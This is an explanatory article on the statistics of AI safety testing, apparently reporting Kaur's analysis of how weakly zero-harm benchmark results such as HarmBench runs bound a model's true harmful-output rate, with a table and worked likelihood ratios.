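Benchmark prompts don't represent ordinary use. Kaur compared prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection. On a measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. The benchmarks may still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

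### What zero observed harms can establish

A test may well find no harmful outputs when harm is rare. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, sets out what such a result can show. The mathematics is elementary. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

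No harmful outputs from 520 prompts therefore puts the rate below 0.57%, and none from 2,100 puts it below 0.14%.

The table gives the chance that a model with a given harmful-output rate will pass a test with no harmful outputs.

| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
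| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Finding no harmful outputs on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a rate of 1%, because that result is 14 times as likely from a model with a 0.5% rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The 0.57% bound also depends on the conditions from the earlier sections. If the judge's sensitivity is 70%, zero flags among 520 outputs gives a bound of 0.57%/0.7, or 0.82%. If the prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, a statistical model that gives each family its own harm rate raises the bound to about 1.2%. If a tenth of the attempts failed and the evaluator knows nothing about them, the worst-case bound is above 10%. Unless the prompts were randomly sampled from real use, the bound applies only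 to prompts like those in the test.

A skilled tester can sometimes learn more from one failed campaign than from thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a tester's campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaigns also succeed against 85% of safe models, the same result divides the odds by only 1.5. The evaluator therefore needs both success rates, and must estimate the rate for unsafe models by testing a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rates.

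The basic counts are often missing too. In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures published by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.
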